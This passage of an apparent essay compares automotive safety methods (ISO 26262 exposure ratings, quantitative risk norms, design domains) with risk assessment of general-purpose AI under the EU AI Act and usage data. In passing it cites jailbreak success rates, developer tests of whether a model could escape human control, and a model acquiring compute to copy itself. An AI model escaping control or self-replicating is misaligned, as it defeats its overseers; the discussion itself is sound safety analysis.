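A single budget for incident frequency covers every cause, including a broken component, a software error and a sensor with too short a range, whereas ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide these causes between them. A budget also accounts for the number of elements in a complex system, because their frequencies can be added. Under ISO 26262, thousands of software elements can each inherit ASIL A from one safety goal, and the goal still counts as ASIL A even if a fault in any one of them would violate it. In a budget, a thousand elements that may each cause one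 violation per billion hours together use up an allowance of a thousand violations per billion hours.

### Objections to the norm

The list of incident types is complete by definition because engineers can add a category for all "other" losses, as Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025) point out in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*. In the example above, engineers would still have to show that all incidents in this category, including those nobody has thought of, together stay below 50 per billion hours. Unknown situations can therefore leave the evidence incomplete even though the list of requirements covers them.

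de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, object that the norm presupposes known accident frequencies, which nobody has before a system is on the road. Test driving alone is a slow way to obtain them. To be 95 per cent confident that deaths occur less than 10 times per billion hours, testers would need about 300 million hours without one.

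The norm also requires developers to state how many deaths they will accept. Warg and colleagues concede that this may be controversial, since it amounts to saying that a company is "allowed to kill and injure these many persons per operational hour". They reply that existing standards also accept some deaths, but leave the number implicit in their integrity levels. This is fair, because a limit on dangerous hardware failures per billion hours also tolerates some risk. However, courts and the public can more easily attack an explicit number. Warg and colleagues deliberately propose none, leaving the upper limit to society and customers, but add that the norm should not fall short of the state of the art.

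A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Warg and colleagues doubt that people would accept self-driving cars that caused far fewer deaths than human drivers if all the victims were children because children were harder to detect. Engineers would need further limits to prevent that.

### Exposure measured from human driving

De Gelder and colleagues keep exposure as a factor but replace expert judgement with data. They had 20 experienced drivers each drive a 50 km route in the Netherlands six times, which gave 63 hours of recordings. They counted how often three kinds of scenario occurred and simulated each with a model of adaptive cruise control and a human driver as backup. They then multiplied exposure by the chance of at least a moderate injury.

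| Scenario | Exposure per hour | Estimated injuries per hour | Roughly one injury every |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead slows down | 20.6 | 5.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 175,000 hours |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.71 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 57,000 hours |
| The car approaches a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 7.68 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 billion hours |

The scenario with the highest exposure does not have the highest risk. Cut-ins are less than a quarter as common as slowing vehicles but are estimated to cause about three times as many injuries, mainly because the backup driver can rarely prevent them. The last figure in the table is very uncertain, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate.

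The exposures come from cars driven by people. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* objects that exposure to a class of scenarios cannot be independent of the ADS. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the studies they reviewed also used data from human drivers, and warn that such data may misstate the exposure of automated vehicles, which may drive differently. The data could overstate or understate exposure. A car that leaves long gaps has more time when the vehicle ahead brakes, but other drivers might cut in front of it more often. Since estimated risk is proportional to exposure, twice as many cut-ins would change the estimate from one injury every 57,000 hours to one every 29,000, if the cut-ins were otherwise the same.

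The objection is weaker for the adaptive cruise control in the case study than for a full ADS, because a person still chooses the road and the lane, and the system controls only speed and following distance. De Gelder and colleagues also acknowledge that the scenarios did not occur at a constant rate, which suggests that exposure depends on factors such as the road layout, the driver and the time of day. They add that the recordings come from one route in daylight and good weather, so the estimates need revision if the system operates elsewhere.

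When they limited the car's braking to 3 m/s² in one simulation, the risk from slowing vehicles rose about fiftyfold. The controller had no information about the weakened brakes and kept its usual gap. Warg and colleagues' argument that reduced braking need not be dangerous therefore depends on the system detecting the fault and changing how it drives.

### Ratings and budgets checked while driving

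If exposure changes with the car's decisions, the car could assess risk as it drives. In *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* (2017), Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues propose that the car continuously rate severity, exposure and controllability, and change its behaviour to lower the resulting ASIL. They take the idea from the chemical industry, where researchers had criticised conventional analyses for giving a picture of risk "frozen in time".

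In their case study, a car with radar-based cruise control and emergency braking is travelling at 72 km/h, 40 metres behind one vehicle and 20 metres ahead of another. The radar mistakes water spray for an obstacle, which could make the car brake sharply and cause the vehicle behind to hit it. The hazard is rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. If the car speeds up and pulls away from the vehicle behind, severity falls to S2 and controllability to C2, which lowers the level to ASIL B. The car can keep pulling away only until a collision with the vehicle in front becomes the greater danger.

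The manoeuvre makes a crash milder and easier to avoid, but exposure remains at E4 throughout. An ASIL normally determines how rigorously engineers develop the brakes, and a lower rating on the road cannot change that work afterwards. Khastgir and colleagues note that the unit that detects the hazard would itself have to meet ASIL D. Warg and colleagues add that such schemes lack a clear goal for what counts as safe.

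Later work takes the risk norm as that goal and derives limits on driving from it. This still requires estimates of exposure, but at a later stage. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses Swedish injury data and an estimate of total hours driven to set limits for collisions with pedestrians at different impact speeds. It then assumes how often pedestrians appear in towns and on highways and calculates how many of these encounters may end in an impact. For example, if the norm allows one impact in 10 million hours and a pedestrian steps into the car's path every 1,000 hours, the car may hit at most one in 10,000 of these pedestrians. If the car chooses quieter streets, where this happens every 10,000 hours, the limit rises to one in 1,000.

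A wrong exposure estimate therefore still matters, but it no longer changes the safety goal. Engineers can correct the estimate without changing the limit of one impact in 10 million hours.

*A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, describes a car that does this kind of calculation itself. The car estimates the chance of each loss from its surroundings, its own capabilities and statistical models of other road users, compares the result with the norm and adjusts its driving. In the paper's example, a pedestrian may step into the road while another vehicle follows behind. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but may cause a rear-end collision. The speed the norm permits depends on how hard the car can brake, and therefore partly on whether anyone is behind it.

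Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) generalise the method in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* and again test it in simulation with a jaywalker and a trailing vehicle, a small part of what a car encounters on the road. The open problems listed in the 2025 safety argument by Gyllenhammar and colleagues include extending the method to all relevant losses, making the calculation practical while the car is driving, and obtaining reliable estimates of what the sensors can see.

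The same argument relies on exposure models built from data that engineers can collect independently of how they build the ADS. This independence is plausible for events that begin outside the car, such as an animal running onto the road. Cut-ins are harder because other drivers react to the car, so the argument includes separate models of that interaction.

### Scenario lists refined step by step

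Other researchers keep the list of scenarios and revise it together with the design. Warg and colleagues describe a method by Neurohr and colleagues (2020) in which experts use driving data to tabulate hazardous scenarios. The engineers then restrict the operational design domain or the car's behaviour, and repeat the analysis until they judge the risk tolerable. This can address the circularity because they can re-estimate exposure after each change in how the car drives.

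Warg and Johansson proposed an iterative method with other colleagues in 2016. It combined situations and hazards, narrowed the function wherever the requirements were too difficult, and repeated this until the list of hazardous events was stable. Warg and Johansson now say that the method did not effectively solve the problem of completeness, and that it was hard to define hazards at the level of driving decisions. They accept that such methods may work for simple systems, such as an unmanned protective vehicle that another group analysed, but doubt that they scale to more advanced ones.

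A list can at least be complete relative to stated assumptions. Zhang and colleagues describe four studies that start from a fixed road layout, a set of possible vehicle movements and the traffic rules, and work out every way a crash could happen. All four concern highways, where such assumptions are easiest to defend. One study compares its list with recordings of real driving and official test scenarios.

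Scenario lists also give engineers more specific requirements. A conventional safety goal can specify a minimum braking capacity and how quickly the car must respond to a fault. With a goal such as "fewer than 70 collisions per billion hours", engineers have to work out the physical requirements later. Warg and colleagues accept this and expect engineers to use scenarios for that work. The disagreement is therefore about whether scenarios should define what counts as safe or only help engineers achieve it.

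### Avoiding what the car cannot handle

When exposure depends on the car's driving policy, ratings are harder to establish, but the car can also reduce risk by lowering its own exposure, which a headlight or a brake cannot do. Khastgir and colleagues mention choosing a route with less traffic or fewer pedestrians and cyclists. A car can also slow down before a blind corner so that it never has to make an emergency stop it might fail to complete.

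Without a human driver, the car itself has to enforce its operational design domain. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that conventional safety engineering often leaves this to a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. An autonomous car may have to refuse a trip that would leave the domain, and it has to respond safely if a sudden change in conditions puts it outside.

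Avoidance can move the risk to other people. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot handle a situation may lower its own crash risk while blocking a fire engine. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents in which the San Francisco fire department reported interference by robotaxis. None definitively led to an injury, but they delayed emergency crews and took up their attention. A risk norm would cover such delays only if its incident types included them.

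### What standards and regulators require

ISO 26262 still governs malfunctions in automated vehicles, but newer rules require explicit criteria for the risk of the whole system. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) explains that EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer of an automated driving system to define acceptance criteria and derive its validation targets from them. For driver assistance, the driver's ability had served as an unstated reference for acceptable risk, but once the system drives, someone has to state a reference explicitly.

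According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole system, whereas manufacturers using ISO 26262 tend to judge each hazard separately. The technical specification ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, suggests quantitative acceptance criteria, and the 2025 safety argument cites this in support of the risk norm. UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 are both closer to an outcome budget than to a table of exposure classes, although neither requires the risk norm.

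The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the January draft of a companion regulation also required the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This requirement compares the system with a person instead of limiting deaths to a fixed frequency.

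According to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This leaves room for both scenario lists and risk norms. Manufacturers must also monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after release (UN News, 2026). Such monitoring can show how often an ADS meets dangerous situations under its own policy, which recordings of human drivers cannot show.

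## Does general-purpose AI have an operational design domain?

An automated car's driving policy affects its exposure, but the manufacturer still specifies what the car does and where it may operate. Developers of general-purpose AI models usually specify neither. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that nobody can assess the risks of these models without such limits. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, and it has been on a preprint server since June 2026. Its argument does not depend on how capable a model is, although the models it names, such as GPT-3 and Bard, are long out of date.

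Risk combines the probability of a hazard with its severity, and both depend on what people use a system for. Khlaaf observes that most assessments of AI examine a model's general properties without specifying a use. The assessor must then consider every possible application, which is too many to work through. An operational design domain would make the problem manageable and show users where a system stops working as intended.

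Khlaaf compares assessing general-purpose AI with certifying aircraft. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and no standard procedure exists for certifying a generic vehicle for all domains. Khlaaf concludes that assessors should assess the risks of each intended use separately, and that they can do this without first working out how to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

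The comparison is a good argument for assessing one use at a time. But developers sell general models before anyone has assessed most of their uses, whereas an airline cannot put an uncertified design into passenger service. Separate assessments therefore protect people only if someone also prevents, or at least notices, unassessed uses.

Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view by considering testing in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. For ordinary machine-learning applications, they favour borrowing the design domain from the car industry, because a structured description of the possible inputs lets testers search systematically for weak points. For foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, they call such a description "practically impossible".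 Testers instead use benchmarks, which can show which model does better on a standard type of task, but not how often a particular product will meet inputs like those in the test.

Mock and colleagues therefore recommend testing the application. If a foundation model writes part of a program, the developers still run the program's usual tests, and passing them justifies confidence in the code whether a person or a model wrote it. The application also determines how reliable the system has to be. Recognising people in front of an automated car requires far more reliability than recommending purchases in a web shop. They acknowledge, however, that companies can build services on foundation models so quickly that some may skip quality assurance altogether.

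### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf proposes a taxonomy with five categories to define a domain for AI. The table shows the taxonomy applied to one of the paper's examples, an image classifier for skin cancer.

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 fields, from arts and culture to security and defence | Human health |
| Users and agents | People who use, own or label data for the system, or whom it affects, with nine possible roles for a "human in the loop" | End user |
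| Vector | The part of the system where a problem enters, such as data, model or interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | 19 characteristics, such as age, disability and race | Race |
| Assets | What an organisation could lose, such as data, computing power or money | Data |

The hazard is that the training data do not properly represent some groups. The trigger event is someone using the classifier on non-white skin, and the possible effect is that it misses more cancers. In the appendix, Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B. The 2 means "critical", the second most severe of four classes, and the B means "probable", the second most frequent of five. The assessors would then choose measures to reduce the risk and rate the hazard again, repeating both steps until no undesirable risk remains.

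However, Khlaaf states that determining the likelihood of a hazard is beyond the scope of the paper. The B therefore shows how to fill in the form and is not based on an estimate. Khlaaf considers the probability of failure an open problem for AI, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

For this classifier, a hospital could make a rough estimate. Suppose the patients it screens have 1,000 skin cancers a year, 200 of them in people with dark skin, and the classifier misses an extra 10 per cent of those 200. The hospital would expect 20 additional missed cancers, while a hospital with only 20 such cases would expect two. The severity of a missed cancer and the classifier's error rate are the same in both hospitals, but exposure differs by a factor of ten. Only someone who knows where the classifier will be used can estimate that exposure.

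Khlaaf's other two examples are an error in an autonomous vehicle's planning software that causes uncontrolled acceleration, and the mental distress of a worker who has to label hateful material. In all three examples, the application is already known, so they show that the categories help analysts describe hazards within a chosen use. None of them covers one general model across several uses.

### A domain, a checklist or a catalogue?

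A design domain has to separate the conditions for which a system is designed from all others. Some of Khlaaf's categories can do this. For example, a developer could restrict a model's application to drafting X-ray reports and its users to trained radiologists. The driving taxonomy that Khlaaf adapts works in the same way. It has categories such as road infrastructure and weather, and a manufacturer defines a design domain by choosing values for them.

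The other categories prompt analysts to consider hazards they might otherwise overlook, much like the guidewords that car engineers apply to each function. They do not describe operating conditions. Protected characteristics and assets concern who or what could be harmed, and no developer could sensibly restrict a chatbot to people without a religion. A vector is where a problem enters the system. Khlaaf asks assessors to go through every category, as they would with a checklist, even where they see no risk.

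The taxonomy is not a situation catalogue either, since it gives no frequencies. Adding them would be a large task, because the 17 applications, eight main kinds of user, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets give 18,088 combinations, without counting vectors. Fixing the application first, as Khlaaf recommends, reduces this to 1,064. But even if someone rated them all, the ratings would still have the splitting problem, because each combination would look rare on its own.

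The categories can help a company write a design domain for one product, as a checklist. The company would still need a way to keep the product inside that domain. A car can detect heavy rain and pull over, but a language model that summarises a patient's notes often cannot detect whether a doctor will rely on the summary or a student will use it for practice. Technical limits on what a system can access may enforce part of the domain.

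### Upstream and downstream safety

Developers of the most capable models mostly rate what a model can do. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "upstream" safety and contrasts it with "downstream" safety, the traditional practice of assessing a product where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the main protection may be a reliable way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

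The upstream frameworks that McDermid and colleagues describe are from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, around 2024. Both developers test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could escape human control. They use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more protection. They give much less weight to the model's application, which is understandable because a general-purpose model has so many applications.

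This makes failure rates hard for safety engineers to interpret. McDermid and colleagues note that the target for dangerous failures in traditional engineering can be one per million hours or fewer, while attempts to "jailbreak" a model (talk it out of its restrictions) may succeed tens of per cent of the time. They leave open whether this is as bad as it looks, because that depends on the context of use.

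### The safety element out of context

ISO 26262 lets suppliers develop car parts whose final use is still unknown. Such a part, for example a microcontroller that several manufacturers may buy, is called a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about how the part will be used and develops it to satisfy them. A manufacturer that installs the part then checks whether the assumptions hold in its own vehicle. McDermid and colleagues think this method resembles the evaluations that AI developers run before they know what customers will build.

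In their experience, the method is difficult even for a fairly simple component. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for electric vehicles. A manufacturer could install one at every wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. A rear-wheel-drive car could have a single motor on the axle or one at each rear wheel. Analysing all these possibilities is more complex than analysing one actual design, and the hazards can differ between them. If a motor on the axle suddenly delivers too much torque, the car surges forward, but a surge at a single wheel can also pull the car to one side.

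The motor has four arrangements, and it turns wheels in all of them. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to make assumptions about medical notes, computer code, school essays and many other uses, and could infer little about the hazards of one use from those of another.

Still, developers could hand over their assumptions. A developer might state, for instance, that it tested a model only on English text and assumed a qualified person would check every output. A company building a medical product in Polish would then know it has to test the model again. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers also pass on general ways in which their models fail, such as "distributional shift", where a model's inputs differ from its training data. Analysts would then work out how these failures could arise in a particular product. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany,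 they would ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same have the same meaning and size. McDermid and colleagues describe this as an idea for research, not a finished method.

The handover also requires someone to receive the assumptions. When people use a model directly through a chat window, there is no manufacturer between the developer and the user to check whether the assumptions hold. Users would have to check them themselves, and they usually don't know the assumptions exist.

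### Does fully automated driving offer a precedent?

SAE J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. A Level 4 system drives without human help only inside its design domain, while a Level 5 system has no such restriction. If engineers can specify a car that drives everywhere, a general-purpose AI might not need a domain either.

But "everywhere" in the standard means only that a Level 5 system must be able to drive on its region's roads under all conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage in a conventional vehicle. The system may stop for a flooded road or a blinding snowstorm because a person would have to stop too. Its only task is driving, on roads built for human drivers, so statistics on human driving remain a useful, though imperfect, guide to the situations it will meet.

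Nobody could set the same limit for general-purpose AI, because no typical person translates contracts, debugs software and gives advice on medication. A regulator could use a different professional as the standard for each task, but it would first have to list the tasks, and would then be back to the separate assessments that Khlaaf recommends. The standard would also fail where people use a model because they cannot do the work themselves. A patient who asks about a drug interaction may be unable to recognise a wrong answer, whereas a passenger can usually see that a road is flooded.

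Level 5 extends the operating conditions of one task, driving, to all those that human drivers can handle. A general-purpose model has no fixed task whose conditions engineers could extend.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have had to define limits of their own. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, decides whether an AI system is "high-risk" largely by its "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cite the Act's definition of this purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, describes this purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

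The Act also covers some use outside that purpose. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that is not in line with the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. ISO 26262 has a similar rule for foreseeable misuse by drivers.

The written definition of an intended purpose, with its context and conditions, closely resembles that of an operational design domain, but an automated car also has to enforce its domain. An AI provider can satisfy the definition of intended purpose with a written description, even if the system cannot detect that someone is using it for something else.

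The classification also differs from an exposure rating because it does not depend on how often a system is used. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, if it is such a product itself, or if its intended use appears in a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and asylum decisions. A recruitment tool is regulated just as strictly if few employers use it. Frequency matters mainly when the Commission considers adding a use to the list, when it must take into account how widely such systems are used or are likely to be used.

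### A purpose before a product

*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces intended purpose to European product safety law and explains why it suits ordinary goods. A manufacturer of geotextiles, the permeable fabrics used to reinforce or drain soil, has to meet one standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. Purpose can also matter in consumer law. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that would have suited most other purposes, because the buyer had bought it for competitions with a height limit and it was two centimetres too tall.

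In both cases, the purpose is known when someone makes or sells the product. According to Boine and Rolnick, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems also assume that the purpose is known by then. Providers must reduce foreseeable risks through design and choose training data that suit the people on whom the system will be used. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know who those people are, and cannot prepare for every use because there are too many and they would require different data.

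Boine and Rolnick, writing before the Act was final, describe how lawmakers repeatedly changed their approach. A November 2021 proposal in the Council, which represents the member states, would have treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so that selling one would not by itself trigger the Act's requirements. In May 2022, the Council instead proposed applying many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk settings. Providers could avoid these obligations by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected them to do so, because adding a sentence to the terms of use would cost far less than compliance.

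Lawmakers eventually added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act now regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. This answers part of Boine and Rolnick's criticism, since a model's developer has duties even if nobody can say what the model is for. But a chatbot built on the model is an AI system, and its intended purpose still determines whether the high-risk rules apply.

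### The law in late 2026

The two sets of rules are at different stages. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Authorities can enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

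*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed its high-risk rules. The rules for the listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026, on quality management for AI providers, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has mainly gained time.

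The European Commission is working out how intended purpose applies to systems with many uses. Under its draft guidelines from May 2026, a provider cannot escape the high-risk rules by leaving the purpose vague. If the provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include those uses, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

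Suppose a company's terms of service prohibit using its general assistant to select job applicants, but its website shows a recruiter ranking CVs with the assistant. The prohibition will not keep the assistant out of the high-risk category. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the company's materials.

A car's design domain covers only the conditions its manufacturer has included, but under the draft, an AI system's intended purpose covers every high-risk use its provider has not excluded. The draft makes the opt-out that Boine and Rolnick feared harder to abuse, but providers still have a strong reason to use it, because a provider that excludes nothing would have to meet requirements for uses and populations it cannot know in advance.

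If a provider excludes high-risk uses, responsibility can pass to its customers. A company that makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the duties of a provider. Boine and Rolnick doubted that many customers could fulfil these duties. Schools, courts and local authorities would need information about the model and its training data, and they would often have to adapt the model to make it accurate enough for their purpose.

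The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Usage policies

The exclusions often appear in a usage policy, which lists what a developer's customers may not do with its model. For many models, this policy is the closest thing to a stated boundary. It differs from a design domain because a developer can permit a use without having shown that the model does it well.

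Boine and Rolnick describe lawyers who used GPT-4 to help write legal briefs and then found that it had invented court cases. A design domain might have prevented this if it had limited the system to legal questions for which someone had tested the accuracy of its citations. A policy that banned weapons, malware and fraud would not have prevented it.

A ban also does not reduce exposure to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 would concern a forbidden use without a policy, and that the policy and its enforcement prevent 90 per cent of these. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would still receive 10,000 of them daily. This exposure would be low on the duration scale of ISO 26262, at 0.01 per cent of use, but its frequency would be about one forbidden request every nine seconds.

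Policies give a developer grounds to close an account, and a company building a product can check them to see which uses the developer will not support. To assign an exposure rating, however, the developer would also need to know how often people break the rules and how often permitted uses go wrong.

### Dangers that come with the capability

Using an operational design domain to limit risk assumes that risk depends on context, which is not obviously true of the gravest dangers. Boine and Rolnick argue that an AI system can be harmful even outside sensitive settings. They cite researchers who altered a drug-discovery model to favor toxicity instead of penalizing it, and obtained about 40,000 possible chemical weapons. A carefully written design domain would have correctly described the model's narrow, beneficial use without removing the danger.

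Someone who wants to cause harm also looks for situations in which a system is dangerous, whereas rain falls whether or not a car has faulty brakes. The share of operating time spent in such situations is therefore the wrong measure for a dangerous capability, as it is for an airbag that has silently failed. If a jailbreak works in 20 per cent of independent attempts, a person who tries ten times has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, however many harmless requests other people make.

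McDermid and colleagues accept that some dangers need separate treatment. They compare them to what aircraft engineers call "particular risks", such as an engine that breaks apart and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could belong in this group. Someone who has the weights can run the model without any of the developer's restrictions.

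Yet they also maintain that nobody can assess a capability's benefit or risk outside an application. A model that can acquire computing resources and run copies of itself might use them to make pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer. Showing that a model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting would make a list of settings unnecessary, but McDermid and colleagues question how strong such an argument can be while nobody fully understands how the models work.

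Tests of capability can indicate how severe the worst outcome might be, even if nobody knows what customers will build, but they cannot show how likely that outcome is, which depends on the context of use. If 20 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeed, there is one successful jailbreak in every 50 million requests when one request in ten million is an attempt, but one in every 5,000 when one in 1,000 is. McDermid and colleagues would divide the work between regulators accordingly. Existing authorities, such as those for shipping, would assess AI within their own fields. National AI regulators would deal with direct uses of general models and with failures that cross several fields, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once.

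## Can records of how AI is used serve as a catalogue?

The chance of harm depends on how people use a model, and developers have records of that use. Experts had to estimate exposure for the VDA catalogue, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request, so in principle it could count how often each situation occurs.

### What developers have counted

Developers can't simply have staff read the conversations, which may contain medical details or trade secrets. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's solution, a tool that uses AI to remove personal information and reports only on groups with a minimum number of conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) explains how researchers use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person is asking for. Anthropic's model Claude answers it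 for every conversation in the sample, and the researcher sees only the categories of answers and their percentages.

Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT use in a 2025 working paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, they had language models classify about 1.1 million de-identified conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so nobody on the team saw what users had written. According to Thoughtful Technologist's commentary, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, and use outside work rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2025. OpenAI now updates such figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026.

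Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) is the latest edition of a series on how people use Claude. Earlier editions each drew on seven days of conversations, while this one samples continuously. It also sorts conversations into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common, at 17 per cent of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent.

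Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to a study of exposure. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own products on Claude. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude scored each call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An exposure rating based on share of use would put these irreversible calls at E2.

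Another study of Claude had very different results. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups run their own studies, each on roughly 250,000 conversations. One of them, the SALT Lab at Stanford University, found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of conversations, a share that would rate as E4. The lab counted a task as consequential if it affects other people or is hard to undo.

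The two figures are compatible, because a long conversation about a contract can matter a great deal without including any irreversible action. But an analyst assigning an exposure class to "serious" use could justify either E2 or E4 from published data.

### A trial entry: an agent in a hospital's records

Suppose an agent has write access to a hospital's live records system in 0.5 per cent of its sessions (an invented figure), and the fault is entering a wrong drug dose. A patient could die, so the severity is S3. If staff would catch the error in fewer than 90 per cent of cases, the controllability is C3. A share of 0.5 per cent is E2 on the duration scale. The three ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.

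This treats a share of sessions as a share of operating time. Suppose the log contains 1,000 sessions, five of them with write access. An ordinary session lasts five minutes and includes 20 tool calls, while a session with write access lasts an hour and includes 600 tool calls, two of which change a record.

| What the analyst counts | With write access | Total | Share | Exposure | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
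| Sessions | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | E2 | B |
| Minutes | 300 | 5,275 | 5.7% | E3 | C |
| Tool calls | 3,000 | 22,900 | 13.1% | E4 | D |
| Tool calls that change a record | 10 | 22,900 | 0.04% | E2 | B |

The formula behind the duration scale, λp, suggests which unit to choose. The fault rate λ and the share p have to use the same unit, and λ should be roughly constant in that unit. If the agent could damage the records with any tool call, the analyst should count all calls made with write access, but if the only danger is a wrong entry, just the calls that change a record.

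The choice of unit makes a large difference in real data too. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports on a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At organisations outside OpenAI, about 17 per cent of active users used Codex, but it produced 63 per cent of output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. Counting interactions would instead give chats more weight. The Economic Index found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session that did so with the coding agent Claude Code had a single human prompt. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) likewise describes a shift in the unit of work from single interactions to long delegated tasks.

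The frequency scale in ISO 26262 is based on typical drivers, which makes it hard to apply to users of a general agent. Most of them will never open a hospital's records, while a ward clerk may do so every day, so an average describes neither group.

ISO deals with a similar difference among trucks by giving example classes for each type of vehicle. By duration, driving on a construction site is E1 for a long-haul truck, E2 for a distribution truck and E4 for a vehicle such as a dumper. A catalogue for agents could have a column for each kind of product. In a product sold only to hospitals, the agent might have write access in 60 per cent of sessions, which would be E4 and give ASIL D. The original 0.5 per cent is an average across that product and thousands of others that have nothing to do with hospitals.

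The analyst also decided how broad the category should be. "Any live system in which a wrong entry could injure someone" would also include pharmacies and ambulance dispatch. If such systems came up in 3 per cent of sessions, the exposure would be E3 and the result ASIL C. The splitting problem is worse here than on the road because nobody has agreed on a standard set of categories. The catalogue entry also assumes that people decide when the agent gets access, and the rating changes if the agent can get access on its own.

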